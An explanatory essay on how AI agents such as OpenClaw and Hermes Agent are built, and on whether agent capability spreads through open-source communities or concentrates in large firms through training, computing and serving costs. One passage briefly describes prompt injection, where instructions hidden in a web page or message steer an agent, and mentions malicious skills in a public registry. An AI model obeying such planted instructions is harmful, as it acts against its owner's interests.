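# Open-source AI agents and whether capability concentrates in large firms

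## What an AI agent is made of and what concentration means

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it take actions towards a goal and use the results to choose what to do next. A language model on its own takes in and produces text. An agent can also search files, change a calendar, run code or send a message. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell agents that use their own models. Since late 2025, volunteers and small groups have also published agent software that anyone can download and run, most notably OpenClaw and Hermes Agent. Whether such software spreads capability widely or leaves it with a few large firms depends partly on which component of the agent is being considered, because different kinds of organisation supply different components.

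### The model and the harness

Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent research, write an agent as a pair: a model and a harness. The model is a very large set of numbers, known as weights or parameters, which a developer has adjusted by training on text and other data. Given a description of the situation, it produces a proposal for the next step. The harness is the software around the model, and the survey divides its work into six parts:

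- turning raw signals, such as screen contents and error messages, into input that the model can use
- choosing what goes into each input
- running the loop of model calls and actions
- converting the model's output into real operations
- storing the history and any files produced
- checking, limiting and repairing what happens

A proposal from the model has no effect until the harness validates it and carries it out.

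Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the loop, whereas Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the two words as synonyms. Anthropic also notes that a test of an agent measures the model and the harness working together, which matters for any comparison of agents.

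Tools, memory and skills reach the model through the harness. A tool is an operation that the harness makes available, with a name, a description and a list of permitted arguments. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a tool for running commands on the user's computer. The tool's arguments include the command, the folder to run it in and a time limit.

An agent's memory can be as simple as a set of plain text files. OpenClaw keeps these on the owner's machine, with one for the owner's preferences, one for lasting facts and decisions, and one for each day's notes. Only what the harness has saved to disk carries over from one session to the next.

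A skill is a set of written instructions, sometimes with code, that tells an agent how to do a particular task. Anthropic developed the common format and released it as an open standard. According to Agent Skills, the standard's website, a skill is a folder containing at least one text file with a name, a description and the instructions. At start-up the agent loads only the names and descriptions. It adds the full instructions to the model's input when a task matches the description, so it can keep many skills available without using much of that input.

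### One task through the loop

Suppose the owner of an OpenClaw agent has connected a calendar and installed a scheduling skill. The owner sends the agent a WhatsApp message asking it to move Thursday's call with a colleague to Friday afternoon. The calendar details below are invented, but the stages follow the *Agent loop* page of OpenClaw's documentation.

1. The message reaches the Gateway, a program that runs continuously on the owner's machine. The Gateway finds the conversation to which the message belongs and puts the request in a queue, so that two runs cannot alter the same conversation at once.
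2. The harness assembles the prompt, which is the text that the model will receive. It contains OpenClaw's standing instructions, the memory files, the descriptions of skills and tools, the earlier conversation and the new message.
3. The harness sends the prompt to the model. Software converts the text into tokens, integers that stand for words or pieces of words, and the model generates new tokens in response. The output is a tool call to open the scheduling skill. The harness opens the file and adds its text to the prompt. One of the instructions is to check for conflicts before moving a meeting.
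4. The harness calls the model again with the longer prompt. This time the output is a tool call to list Friday's events. The harness checks the arguments against the tool's declared format, queries the calendar and appends the result: the owner is free from two o'clock to three.
5. A further model call produces an instruction to move the event to two o'clock. If the owner's settings require approval for such changes, the harness waits for it. It then updates the calendar and appends the confirmation.
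6. The next model call produces ordinary text and no tool call. The harness sends the text to WhatsApp as the reply, saves the conversation and ends the run.

The whole task takes four model calls and three tool calls. In pseudocode the loop is short:

```
context = instructions + memory + skill and tool descriptions + conversation
context = context + new message

repeat:
    output = model(context)
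    if output contains tool calls:
        results = run the permitted tool calls
        context = context + output + results
    else:
        send output to the user
        save the conversation
        stop
```

Other agents follow almost the same pattern. Nous Research's *Agent Loop Internals* describes a turn of Hermes Agent in a dozen lines, and the main difference is an added step that compresses long conversations. Bolin (2026) describes Codex's similar loop in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. Real harnesses add exceptions to the stopping rule. In OpenClaw, for example, a provider can signal that the model has not finished even when its latest output is plain text, and by default the harness ends an attempt with a given model after 48 hours.

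The prompt grows with every step of the loop. Each model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens for one call, and Bolin notes that an agent might exhaust it by making hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. Harnesses therefore use compaction, which replaces the accumulated history with a shorter version once it passes a threshold. Before compacting, OpenClaw runs a hidden turn in which the model can save important facts to the memory files. Much of the engineering in a harness deals with problems like this, which become more pressing as tasks get longer. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026), a framework from the United Nations University, links the growing importance of the harness to the move from single answers to long-running work.

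### Who can supply each layer

The model and the harness can run on different computers. A personal agent's harness usually runs on its owner's machine and sends each prompt over the internet to a data centre where a company runs the model. An agent depends on five layers, from the chips at the bottom to its deployment, meaning the computer and accounts someone uses to run it.

| Layer | Who can supply it | What entry roughly requires |
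|---|---|---|
| Chips | A few designers, such as Nvidia, and still fewer manufacturers; cloud companies rent the chips out | Billions of dollars, specialist engineers and access to advanced factories |
| Model | Large AI companies, well-funded laboratories, public research consortia | A large cluster of chips, training data and research staff |
| Harness | Companies, small groups, individual programmers | Programming skill and a model to test with |
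| Skills | Anyone who can write clear instructions | A text file |
| Deployment | Companies, hosting services, private individuals | A computer that stays on, plus access to a model |

The computing needed to enter the model layer varies widely. Guo and colleagues report that the largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, took 30.84 million hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips. A cluster of 10,000 such chips would take about four months to do this. At a smaller scale, the non-profit institute Ai2 trained its 32-billion-parameter model OLMo 2 on a network of 160 machines with H100 chips, according to The Decoder's *OLMo 2 32B sets a new standard for true open source LLMs*. Neither model is near the frontier of late 2026. A group can also adapt weights that another developer has published, which avoids most of the training.

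freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* lists the requirements for deployment as the free software package Node.js, a paid Anthropic account, WhatsApp on a phone, some comfort with typed commands and a machine that stays on. A laptop is enough for testing, and an old desktop or a small rented server is enough for permanent use.

Hardware requirements rise when the owner also wants to run the model locally. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared the best scores at each level of hardware, using the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. In September 2026, the best model that fitted on one server scored ten points below the top score, and the best that fitted on a single graphics chip scored twenty-three points below it.

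### Open-source software, open weights and full releases

People use the word "open" for very different kinds of releases. Open-source software is software whose source code anyone may use, change and redistribute. Source code is the form in which programmers write software, so anyone who has it can see how the program works and build a modified version. OpenClaw is open source in this sense. The harness of OpenAI's Codex is too, so an open licence does not make a project independent of large firms. In a community project, contributors develop the software in public and do not all work for one company.

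An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run on their own hardware and train further. The developer usually does not release the training data or the code used to filter the data and run the training. Without these, outsiders cannot rebuild the model and have difficulty investigating why it behaves as it does. A closed model's weights stay on the developer's servers, so users can only send requests through the developer's service.

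The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a separate definition for AI in 2024. To meet it, developers must provide a machine-learning system's parameters, the complete code used to train and run it, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. They need not release data they cannot lawfully share, but they must describe all the training data, including where it came from and how they selected and processed it. Weights alone do not qualify, whatever their licence. The OSI's *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) reports that the organisation held the first of a series of meetings on the definition's future in November 2026.

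Few prominent models meet the standard. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none came with the data recipe the OSI asks for. Full releases do exist. Ai2 (2025) published Olmo 3 with its entire training set of 5.9 trillion tokens, and a Swiss public consortium released the weights, data and training code of a national model trained on public supercomputers. The extra material has practical uses. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) describes how researchers at Arb Research and several universities used Olmo 3's training data and intermediate versions to show that reworded copies of test questions can inflate a model's apparent progress. They could not have done this with the final weights alone. Because developers often release some components and withhold others, the European Open Source AI Index records data, weights, training code, documentation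 and licences separately for each model.

An agent can combine several of these categories. For example, when an open-source harness calls a closed model, the user can read and change the harness but not the model. Part of the agent's working state may also be unreadable. Bolin explains that when a Codex conversation grows too long, OpenAI's server returns a shortened version with an encrypted item that preserves the model's understanding of the earlier exchange. Users can read the code that handles this item but not the item's content.

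### What "capability" and "concentration" can mean

"Capability" may refer to creating a frontier model, building an agent on somebody else's model, or running an agent. The frontier is the best performance that any publicly available system has reached at a given date. These abilities are distributed very differently. A small team can write a good harness without owning any training chips, and somebody who has never programmed an agent can follow a guide and run one on an old desktop. A statement such as "anyone can now have a capable agent" may therefore be true of running agents but not of creating the models they use.

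"Concentration" is just as ambiguous. It may mean that few organisations produce the models, that few own the computing power used to train and run them, or that few can refuse service, so that an agent stops working when one of them closes an account. A company can produce a model without owning any of this computing power if it rents from a cloud provider. A laboratory that publishes its weights is still one of a small number of producers, but it cannot withdraw copies that others have already downloaded. Companies that do not produce models may also be able to refuse service. In the scheduling example, WhatsApp and the calendar service could each block the agent.

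Two common measures of concentration are the top share and the Gini coefficient. The top share is the fraction of a total held by the largest holder or the largest few, such as the percentage of all agent requests that go to the three biggest model providers. The Gini coefficient summarizes the whole distribution in one number, which ranges from 0 when every holder has the same amount to almost 1 when one holder among many has everything.

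Measured concentration depends on what one counts. Suppose that 10,000 people each run one copy of OpenClaw at home, with skills from hundreds of authors, and that 9,000 of them use the same company's closed model. The Gini coefficient across operators is 0, because each person runs 0.01% of the agents. But one model provider has a 90% share and could halt 9,000 agents by refusing their requests. OpenClaw works with both hosted and local models, so the owners could switch. If all 9,000 moved to the same open-weight model on their own machines, no model provider could cut them off, but they would still rely on a model made by a single laboratory and depend on that laboratory for any successor.

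## The case that communities can build capable agents

The owners of those 10,000 OpenClaw agents could change supplier because the project's developers wrote the harness to work with many models. People who believe that communities can produce agents close to the best attach great importance to this freedom. They accept that a few companies train the strongest models, but argue that this gives those companies little hold over agents, for four reasons:

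- Harnesses are cheap to write, so volunteers and small groups can enter.
- Users know their own needs better than a supplier does, so they build useful features early.
- Contributors share their improvements, so each user benefits from everyone else's work.
- Models are interchangeable supplies, so a harness can use whichever is best or cheapest at the time.

If all four are true, a community can keep its agent near the frontier without training a frontier model.

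Peter Steinberger announced OpenClaw in January 2026 in *Introducing OpenClaw*, which summed up the aim as "Your assistant. Your machine. Your rules." In March 2026 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said at the company's GTC conference that "every company in the world today needs to have an OpenClaw strategy", a remark that OpenClaw later quoted. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, compares AI with the early web, where one company tried to control access and an open community prevented it. "The same play is running again, one layer up," Krikorian writes. Both organisations have an interest in the argument, because Nvidia sells chips for agents whichever model they use and Mozilla exists to promote open technology.

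### How OpenClaw grew

Steinberger is an Austrian programmer who had earlier founded PSPDFKit, a PDF software company. By OpenClaw's account, he built the first version as a weekend project because he was "annoyed it didn't exist". Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, dates the code repository to 24 November 2025. *ASTELD*, a classification of agent systems (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), describes the early program as a process on a Mac that took instructions over WhatsApp and carried them out by running commands and changing files. It had no plug-ins or catalogue of skills.

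The programmer Simon Willison (2026) traced the project's names through the change history of its README, the repository's introductory page. Warelay became CLAWDIS on 3 December, Clawdbot in early January, Moltbot on 27 January and OpenClaw on 30 January. The subtitle also changed, from "WhatsApp Relay CLI", meaning a relay operated by typed commands, to "Personal AI Assistant" by 19 December. In twenty-five days the project had gone from relaying messages to general assistance. Steinberger adopted the name Moltbot after Anthropic's lawyers asked him to reconsider "Clawd", a pun on Anthropic's model Claude. He replaced Moltbot three days later because the name "never quite rolled off the tongue".

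The relay is still at the centre of the design. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*, each machine runs one Gateway, which holds the connections to WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack and other chat services. The desktop app, browser page and command line connect to it as clients. Phones and other computers can connect as "nodes", each with a declared set of commands it can carry out. Because everything passes through one program, the owner can reach the same agent, with the same memory and skills, from any of these places. OpenClaw now works with 29 chat channels.

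For two months the project attracted modest attention. Then, at the end of January, it gained 60,000 stars in four days, according to Li and colleagues. A star on GitHub, the website that hosts the code, is a bookmark that any account holder can add with one click.

| Date in 2026 | GitHub stars | Contributors | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January | 117,532 | – | Ecosyste.ms |
| 15 February | 196,000 | 600 | Willison |
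| 3 March | 250,829 | – | Li and colleagues |
| 17 April | 359,370 | – | OpenClaw |
| Late April | over 360,000 | over 1,800 | Li and colleagues |

Contributions are better evidence than stars of whether a community is building the software, because they take work, while stars measure attention. By mid-February OpenClaw had 10,000 commits, or recorded sets of changes, and a later copy of its repository contains 57,987. Steinberger wrote in January that the project had "grown far beyond what I could maintain alone". He joined OpenAI in February, and a non-profit foundation now looks after the project.

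Version 2.0 followed on 30 August. OpenClaw counts 933 contributors to that release, 569 of them new. They produced over 16,000 pull requests (proposed changes), about half of all those the project had ever accepted. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) lists changes to nearly every part of the software, including installation, memory, skills and security. The installer now looks for model subscriptions, access keys and local models already on the computer, and several people can work with one agent in a shared session. The developers had previously published 106 releases in 230 days. They spent nearly seven weeks on this one because the work had outgrown both the code's foundations and their release process.

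### Hermes Agent and the problem of counting users

OpenClaw's main open-source rival is Hermes Agent, which Nous Research released in February 2026. Nous is a New York company with venture funding, including a $50 million round in 2025 led by the investment firm Paradigm. It trains models, mostly by adapting weights that other laboratories have published. Hermes Agent is therefore a company's product released under an open licence, although outsiders contribute to it.

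The two agents differ most in how they acquire skills. OpenClaw's owners mostly install skills that other people have written, although the agent can also write its own. Hermes Agent routinely writes skills itself. After a complicated task, the model can save the successful procedure as a skill, and correct it if a later attempt reveals a mistake. For example, an agent that works out how to export a report from an accounting website can save the steps and follow them next time. The agent stores what it learns in a text file rather than in the model's weights, so the owner can read it, edit it or give it to a different model.

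*Hermes Agent Challenges OpenClaw*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Hermes Agent has overtaken OpenClaw in tokens used per day on OpenRouter. OpenRouter passes requests from apps to hundreds of models and ranks the apps that agree to be counted. Before that, OpenRouter's *App & Agent Rankings* (2026) put OpenClaw at 671 billion tokens a day and Hermes Agent at 12.6 billion. In early December, OpenRouter's statistics page *OpenClaw* ranked the project ninth for the day.

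Token counts measure how much text the models processed, which may be a poor guide to how much they achieved. Some users complain that Hermes Agent uses more tokens than OpenClaw for the same work, which would raise its rank without making it more useful. OpenRouter also cannot count owners who send requests directly to a model company or run a model at home.

Download counts are also hard to interpret. DepScope's *openclaw*, an entry in an index of software packages, listed 3,064,463 weekly downloads for a version from June 2026. These came through npm, the registry that distributes OpenClaw's package. Amplifying's *npm downloads* explains that npm counts installations rather than people, and that one company's automated testing can install a package thousands of times. Daily installations of OpenAI's Codex jumped from about 1 million to between 13 and 46 million for a week in May 2026,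 then fell back.

OpenClaw has a great many users, but nobody has a reliable count of them. In mid-2026 OpenClaw announced 4.5 million new "claws" a week without defining a claw, while its website cites a Fast Company profile's figure of half a million systems running the software. If both figures are right, most new claws cannot be lasting installations on separate machines. The foundation itself has limited data, because by default an installation sends it only a daily version check, which the owner can turn off.

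### What it costs to write a harness

A capable harness can be very small. In 2025 researchers at Princeton and Stanford published mini-SWE-agent, a programming agent whose core is about a hundred lines of Python. The same group had created SWE-bench, which tests whether agents can fix real bugs reported in open-source programs, and SWE-agent, a larger harness with special tools for viewing and editing code.

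In its original form, mini-SWE-agent has one tool, the shell, which is the program that runs typed commands. The harness gives the model a task, runs the command the model replies with, adds the output to the conversation, and repeats this until the model signals that it has finished. Each command runs in a fresh process, so changing folder in one command doesn't affect the next. The harness never shortens or summarizes the conversation, and it has no long-term memory or skill catalogue. With the strongest models of 2025, it still solved well over half of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of the SWE-bench test.

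Many people have written personal agents too. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in a post Willison quotes, was wary of running OpenClaw but liked an alternative, NanoClaw, because its core of roughly 4,000 lines "fits into both my head and that of AI agents". *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) lists 31 such agents, including OpenClaw, in languages from Python to Zig. One is a single file that works through Telegram, and another runs on a microcontroller, the kind of small chip found in household devices. The list shows how easily people can enter the field, though it does not rank the agents by quality.

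Low cost alone did not produce useful agents, as AutoGPT illustrates. Toran Bruce Richards, a game developer, published it in March 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4. The user typed in a goal, and the program repeatedly prompted the model to make a plan, criticise it and choose a command. Li, Shu and colleagues call it the first viral demonstration of an autonomous agent. It gained more than 100,000 GitHub stars within weeks, but it often repeated steps or lost track of the goal, and few people came to rely on it. Agents now use much the same loop, but the models available to OpenClaw in late 2025 were far better at choosing commands and recovering from errors. Those improvements came from the companies that trained the models.

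Models have also made the harness itself easier to write. Steinberger is said to have "prompted it into existence", and he calls pull requests "prompt requests". The project's README welcomes contributions written with AI. One programmer can therefore do what once took a team, which strengthens the case for communities, but this depends partly on coding models that large companies sell.

Writing a harness also takes much less work than maintaining a popular one. A hundred lines of code are enough for an agent that works in a shell. OpenClaw has to keep working with 29 chat channels, three desktop operating systems and many models as their owners change them. Version 2.0 included 16,000 pull requests, a rough indication of the work involved.

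### What users know

*Democratizing Innovation*, by the economist Eric von Hippel (2005), provides the main theory behind the claim that users know best. Information about needs is "sticky", meaning that it is hard to pass from the person who has the need to a manufacturer elsewhere. A user who can build a solution doesn't have to pass it on. Von Hippel focuses particularly on "lead users", who meet a need before most of the market does and expect to gain a lot from solving it. In the surveys he reviews, between 10 and nearly 40 per cent of users, ranging from surgeons to extreme sports participants, had developed or modified products for their own use. Manufacturers often adopted the successful designs later.

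Steinberger fits the description of a lead user because he wanted to direct his computer from his phone and could not find a program that let him. OpenClaw's developers also built the shared sessions in version 2.0 for their own use, then released them to everyone. They were using their own agents to prepare the release and wanted to hand tasks to one another, but could not bring in a colleague without losing the agent's context.

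Other users have needs that a large company would be unlikely to study. Nous Research collects their accounts of what they have built with Hermes Agent. One founder, exhausted by running a start-up alone, set up seven assistants, including one to track sign-ups and another to watch for technical failures. A business owner says that a support agent now solves 90 per cent of the firm's IT problems without help. Nous Research, as the supplier, selected these success stories, so they are better evidence of the variety of uses than of how often such projects work.

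There is some evidence that companies followed. In February 2026 Willison named control from a phone and scheduled tasks as the two great attractions of OpenClaw and similar agents. That same week, Anthropic added remote control to Claude Code, its programming agent, and recurring tasks to Cowork, its agent for general work. Anthropic may have planned both features independently, but von Hippel's theory predicts this order. The order also suggests a limit to the community's advantage, because if a large company can offer a similar feature within three months, users may discover what is worth building and still buy it from the company.

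### How improvements spread

Von Hippel also found that users often give their designs away. They benefit from using the invention whether or not they sell it, and others may improve it. Yochai Benkler (2002), a legal scholar, asks in *Coase's Penguin* how large numbers of such people can work together without a manager's orders or a market price. He calls this "commons-based peer production", and his main example is the operating system Linux. People choose their own tasks, which helps because they usually know their abilities and interests better than a manager does. For peer production to succeed, Benkler argues, the work must divide into modules that people can complete separately, many of the modules must be small, and combining them must take little effort.

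Skills meet the first two conditions very well. One person can write a skill in an afternoon without affecting any other skill. ClawHub, OpenClaw's public skill registry, had over 40,000 entries by April 2026, according to Li, Shu and colleagues, although some early entries turned out to be malicious. Projects also share code. In the README, OpenClaw's developers thank Mario Zechner for pi, the small open-source agent on which they based OpenClaw's agent loop. The skills that Hermes Agent writes for itself, however, help only their owner until somebody publishes them.

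Combining changes to the harness has been much harder. In his January announcement, Steinberger described an "insane influx" of proposals and problem reports. By 17 April, the OpenClaw repository had more than 5,000 unresolved problem reports and more than 5,000 open pull requests. AI makes the backlog worse because it can generate a proposed change in minutes, but a maintainer still has to decide whether the change is safe and worth having.

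The project responded by hiring full-time staff from the community, whom the foundation pays with donors' money. The foundation has also built its own tools to help process contributions. This is consistent with Benkler's account, in which peer production can rely on a small paid core to integrate contributions. But a project of OpenClaw's size needs money, and some of the donors are companies that sell models.

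### Models as interchangeable suppliers

OpenClaw's design makes it easy to change models. According to OpenClaw's documentation, there is "no hidden state" apart from the agent's plain text memory files, so a new model can read the same files and skills. Since November 2026 the software has also been able to get information about new models from an online catalogue, so owners can try one without waiting for an update. The foundation says the code doesn't favour any laboratory's model.

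Owners use this freedom. OpenRouter recorded 504 different models in use by OpenClaw agents. Of the ten that processed the most tokens in the month to early December 2026, eight came from Chinese companies, one from Nvidia and one from OpenAI. The leader, StepFun's Step 5 Preview, handled 3.03 trillion tokens. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna handled 125 billion, less than 2 per cent of the total for the ten. Software developers more widely also mix models, and half of those in a 2026 survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData used both open and closed ones.

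In March 2026, as OpenClaw spread through China and its star count passed that of every other software project on GitHub, some observers concluded that models were becoming commodities. A commodity, such as wheat or copper, is a product that buyers regard as much the same whoever supplies it, so sellers compete mainly on price. The argument runs as follows:

1. An agent's owner wants a task done and has no particular interest in which model does it.
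2. Many everyday tasks, such as sorting email or moving a meeting, are within the ability of several models.
3. The harness makes it cheap to switch between those models.
4. Owners will therefore choose by price, and competition will push the price towards the cost of running the model.
5. Profit and influence will then move elsewhere, for instance to the harness, to the owner's data or to the makers of chips.

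Falling prices offer some support for this case. Mozilla calculates that the lowest price for a model at the level of GPT-4 fell about sixtyfold in 45 months. In August 2026, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter by token volume had open weights, so any hosting company with suitable hardware can usually offer them and compete for customers. But that same month, the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek raised its output prices by between 2.3 and 4.6 times, which Mozilla identifies as the first increase in the list price of an open model.

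OpenRouter's figures probably overstate how readily owners switch. People who choose a routing service are likely to be comparing prices, while those who connect a ChatGPT or Claude subscription directly to OpenClaw don't appear in the data. GPT-4's level of performance is also a standard from 2023, and its price could fall steeply while a few companies still charged whatever they liked for the best performance.

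In the January announcement, OpenClaw's creator, Steinberger, also advised owners to "use strong models" because of prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions for the agent in a web page or message. A weak model is more likely to obey those instructions. Two models that can both reschedule a meeting may therefore differ a great deal in how safely they can read a stranger's email. Step 2 of the argument covers routine work, but not necessarily the conditions in which an agent does it.

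The first objection to the commodity argument is that OpenClaw's contributors built a harness but trained no model. Companies produced the models that propose each step. Easy switching gives owners bargaining power over those companies, but it does not enable the community to replace them. Benkler's theory suggests why. He argues that peer production became possible because its main input was human effort and many people already had the necessary equipment, a networked computer, at home. Those conditions hold for writing a harness or a skill, but training a frontier model takes a large cluster of specialised chips for months, and volunteers cannot assemble one by each contributing a small module.

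Supporters can reply that communities do not need to train models as long as several laboratories publish weights. Competition among these laboratories keeps prices low, and users keep the models they have downloaded. New models must still come from organisations that can afford to train them and decide to release them.

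## The case that capability concentrates in large firms

The case for concentration starts with the cost of training a new frontier model, which is far more than volunteers can raise. Its supporters can accept that a good harness is cheap to write, but they argue that free harnesses increase the demand for strong models. They add that the firms with the strongest models can also own or rent the most computing power, run models more cheaply and learn from their users, and that some of these firms control services that agents have to reach.

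In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) give an economic account of this tendency in the market for foundation models, large models that developers can adapt to many uses. They found fierce competition among the leading laboratories in 2024 and asked whether it could last. They argue that if a model could one day do any mental work, its market would be the whole economy, and the firm that controlled it would gain political as well as economic power.

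*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026; first released in October 2025) applies similar reasoning to agents. People may differ in whether they can get an agent, how good it is, and how many they can run at once. So a community that solves the problem of access could still leave its users with weaker or fewer agents than a large company has.

### The fixed cost of training

Korinek and Vipra divide the cost of a model into three parts. Pre-training, which produces a general model from a huge collection of text, is the largest. Adapting the model to a particular use costs less, and answering a single query costs very little. A developer pays for pre-training before the first user arrives, and the bill is the same however many users follow. The average cost of one user is therefore:

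```
cost per user = training bill / number of users
              + queries per user × cost per query
```

If each user sends 1,000 queries over the model's life and each query costs 0.2 cents to answer, running the model costs $2 per user, whatever the size of the firm. The difference in cost per user between large and small firms comes from training the model.

| Users | Running cost per user | Total per user, $500 million training bill | Total per user, $5 billion training bill |
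|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $2 | $502 | $5,002 |
| 100 million | $2 | $7 | $52 |
| 1 billion | $2 | $2.50 | $7 |

With the smaller bill of $500 million, a firm with a billion users can charge $3 each and make a profit. A firm with a million users would lose $499 per user at that price. But the advantage of size levels off, because going from one billion users to two billion would save only another 25 cents per user. A large market therefore has room for several firms when the bill is $500 million, and for fewer when it is $5 billion. Korinek and Vipra think rising training costs increasingly push the market towards natural monopoly, in which one firm can supply the market more cheaply than two. But the market for AI is also growing, and they consider it unclear whether training costs or the market will grow faster.

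The cost of a single training run has risen, though less than some people expected. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, charts estimates up to July 2026 and puts the most expensive run in the hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. Korinek and Vipra cited a long-term trend in which spending roughly tripled each year. At that rate, the cost would have reached nearly $4 billion by 2026, up from the $130 million estimated for Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. In an older study, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, expected the largest runs to pass $1 billion by 2027. All these figures are outsiders' estimates and very uncertain.

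The final run is only a small part of what a new model costs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that about $500 million of this went on the final training of models it released. Experiments, generating training data and basic research took the rest. Total spending has since grown much further:

- OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). This pays for serving users as well as research.
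- Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023, as You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, calculates.

Firms this large can also raise money on this scale. Anthropic's share offering in November 2026 raised $81 billion, the most on record, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

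The best reply is that imitation costs less than invention. Epoch AI points out that if most of the money goes on finding out what works, a competitor who learns the answer could reproduce the result for a fraction of the original cost. In the table, a follower that repeats a $5 billion programme for $500 million reaches the leader's cost of $7 per user with a tenth of the users. History supports this. GPT-4 was alone in the lead when Korinek and Vipra first circulated their paper in September 2023. Fourteen months later, sixteen laboratories had models that beat the original GPT-4. Elon Musk founded one of them, xAI, in March 2023, and 17 months later it released a model that ranked among the top three.

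Korinek and Vipra think the rise of xAI shows that the market is open to "someone willing to spend the requisite amounts". A billionaire is more likely to meet that condition than a community project. Newcomers also have less to imitate, because the leading laboratories publish much less about their methods than they did before ChatGPT. They must hire people who know those methods, often from the leaders themselves, and pay them a premium because researchers prefer to work where there is plenty of computing power.

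### Who owns the computing power

Ownership of that computing power is highly concentrated. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone owns around a quarter of the computing power sold since 2022, about three-quarters of it in chips that Google designed, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* Computing power is also concentrated geographically. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72 per cent of the computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States.

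The laboratories that use the most computing power do not always own it. Epoch AI estimated how much each of five laboratories used in December 2025. The estimates are in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak speed as the chips used. The last column draws on Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

| Laboratory | Computing power used (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Where it comes from |
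|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Mostly its parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Mostly its parent company |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Mostly its own data centres |

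OpenAI probably used the most computing capacity while owning very little of it, so a laboratory does not need its own data centres to compete. Owners even rent capacity to their rivals. For example, SpaceX, which bought xAI, now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google.

Supporters of the concentration case reply that AI laboratories depend on the large firms that rent them computing power. Korinek and Vipra warned in 2024 that Microsoft, then OpenAI's only cloud provider, was developing competing models and could use its position to stifle OpenAI. OpenAI has since added other suppliers, which weakens that example. However, large technology firms also hold growing stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, as Siegler (2026) describes in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*. These stakes don't bring control, and Siegler interprets them as a hedge in case the investors' own models fail. But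 they allow the owners of computing power to profit whichever of these laboratories wins.

A community project could in principle rent chips as OpenAI does, but the obstacle is scale. OpenAI's computing power grew about seventeenfold in two years, and Epoch AI estimates that a million H100-equivalents could run dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once. A project that rented enough chips for only one such run would have none left for the experiments that take most of a frontier laboratory's research budget.

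### Serving models to many users

Large firms can also answer each query more cheaply. Chips must hold a model's weights in memory and read through them again for every step of the output. If a hundred users are waiting, the chips can process their requests together, so that each read serves all of them. A company with users in every time zone can also keep its chips busy day and night, while someone who runs the same model at home pays for a whole machine that sits idle most of the time.

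Any firm with the traffic can have this advantage, even if it didn't train the model. A hosting company can process requests from thousands of customers together on an open-weight model, so users of open models can have much the same efficiency. The cost of running agents is also falling for everyone. Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to serve agents grew 4.6 times while raw computing power grew 2.6 times, so each unit of computing power could do about 1.8 times as much. Sharp and colleagues accept that if prices keep falling, start-ups could run operations that once needed a large staff.

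It is less clear that competition holds down the price of the best models. In 2024, Korinek and Vipra reported that the leading laboratories charged barely enough to cover the cost of answering queries. They compared this to Bertrand competition, in which sellers of near-identical products undercut one another until the price equals the cost of supplying one more unit. A more recent post on the forum LessWrong, *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain*, estimates that Anthropic keeps 83 to 89 per cent of its list prices after paying to run its models, which would make the price roughly six to nine times the running cost. The estimate is shaky because it relies on guesses about the size of the models, and the margin isn't all profit because it must also cover training. If the figure is even roughly right, though, buyers do not treat the strongest models as commodities.

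Very low prices could also reduce the number of firms. If the price of a query falls to its running cost, no firm can recover the cost of training, and only those with other income can continue. Korinek and Vipra note that digital platforms in the early 2000s lost heavily for years before a few came to dominate. They suspect that rising costs contributed to Microsoft's 2024 hiring of most of the staff of the laboratory Inflection AI in exchange for a $650 million licensing deal. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that a collapse like those of the railway age could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

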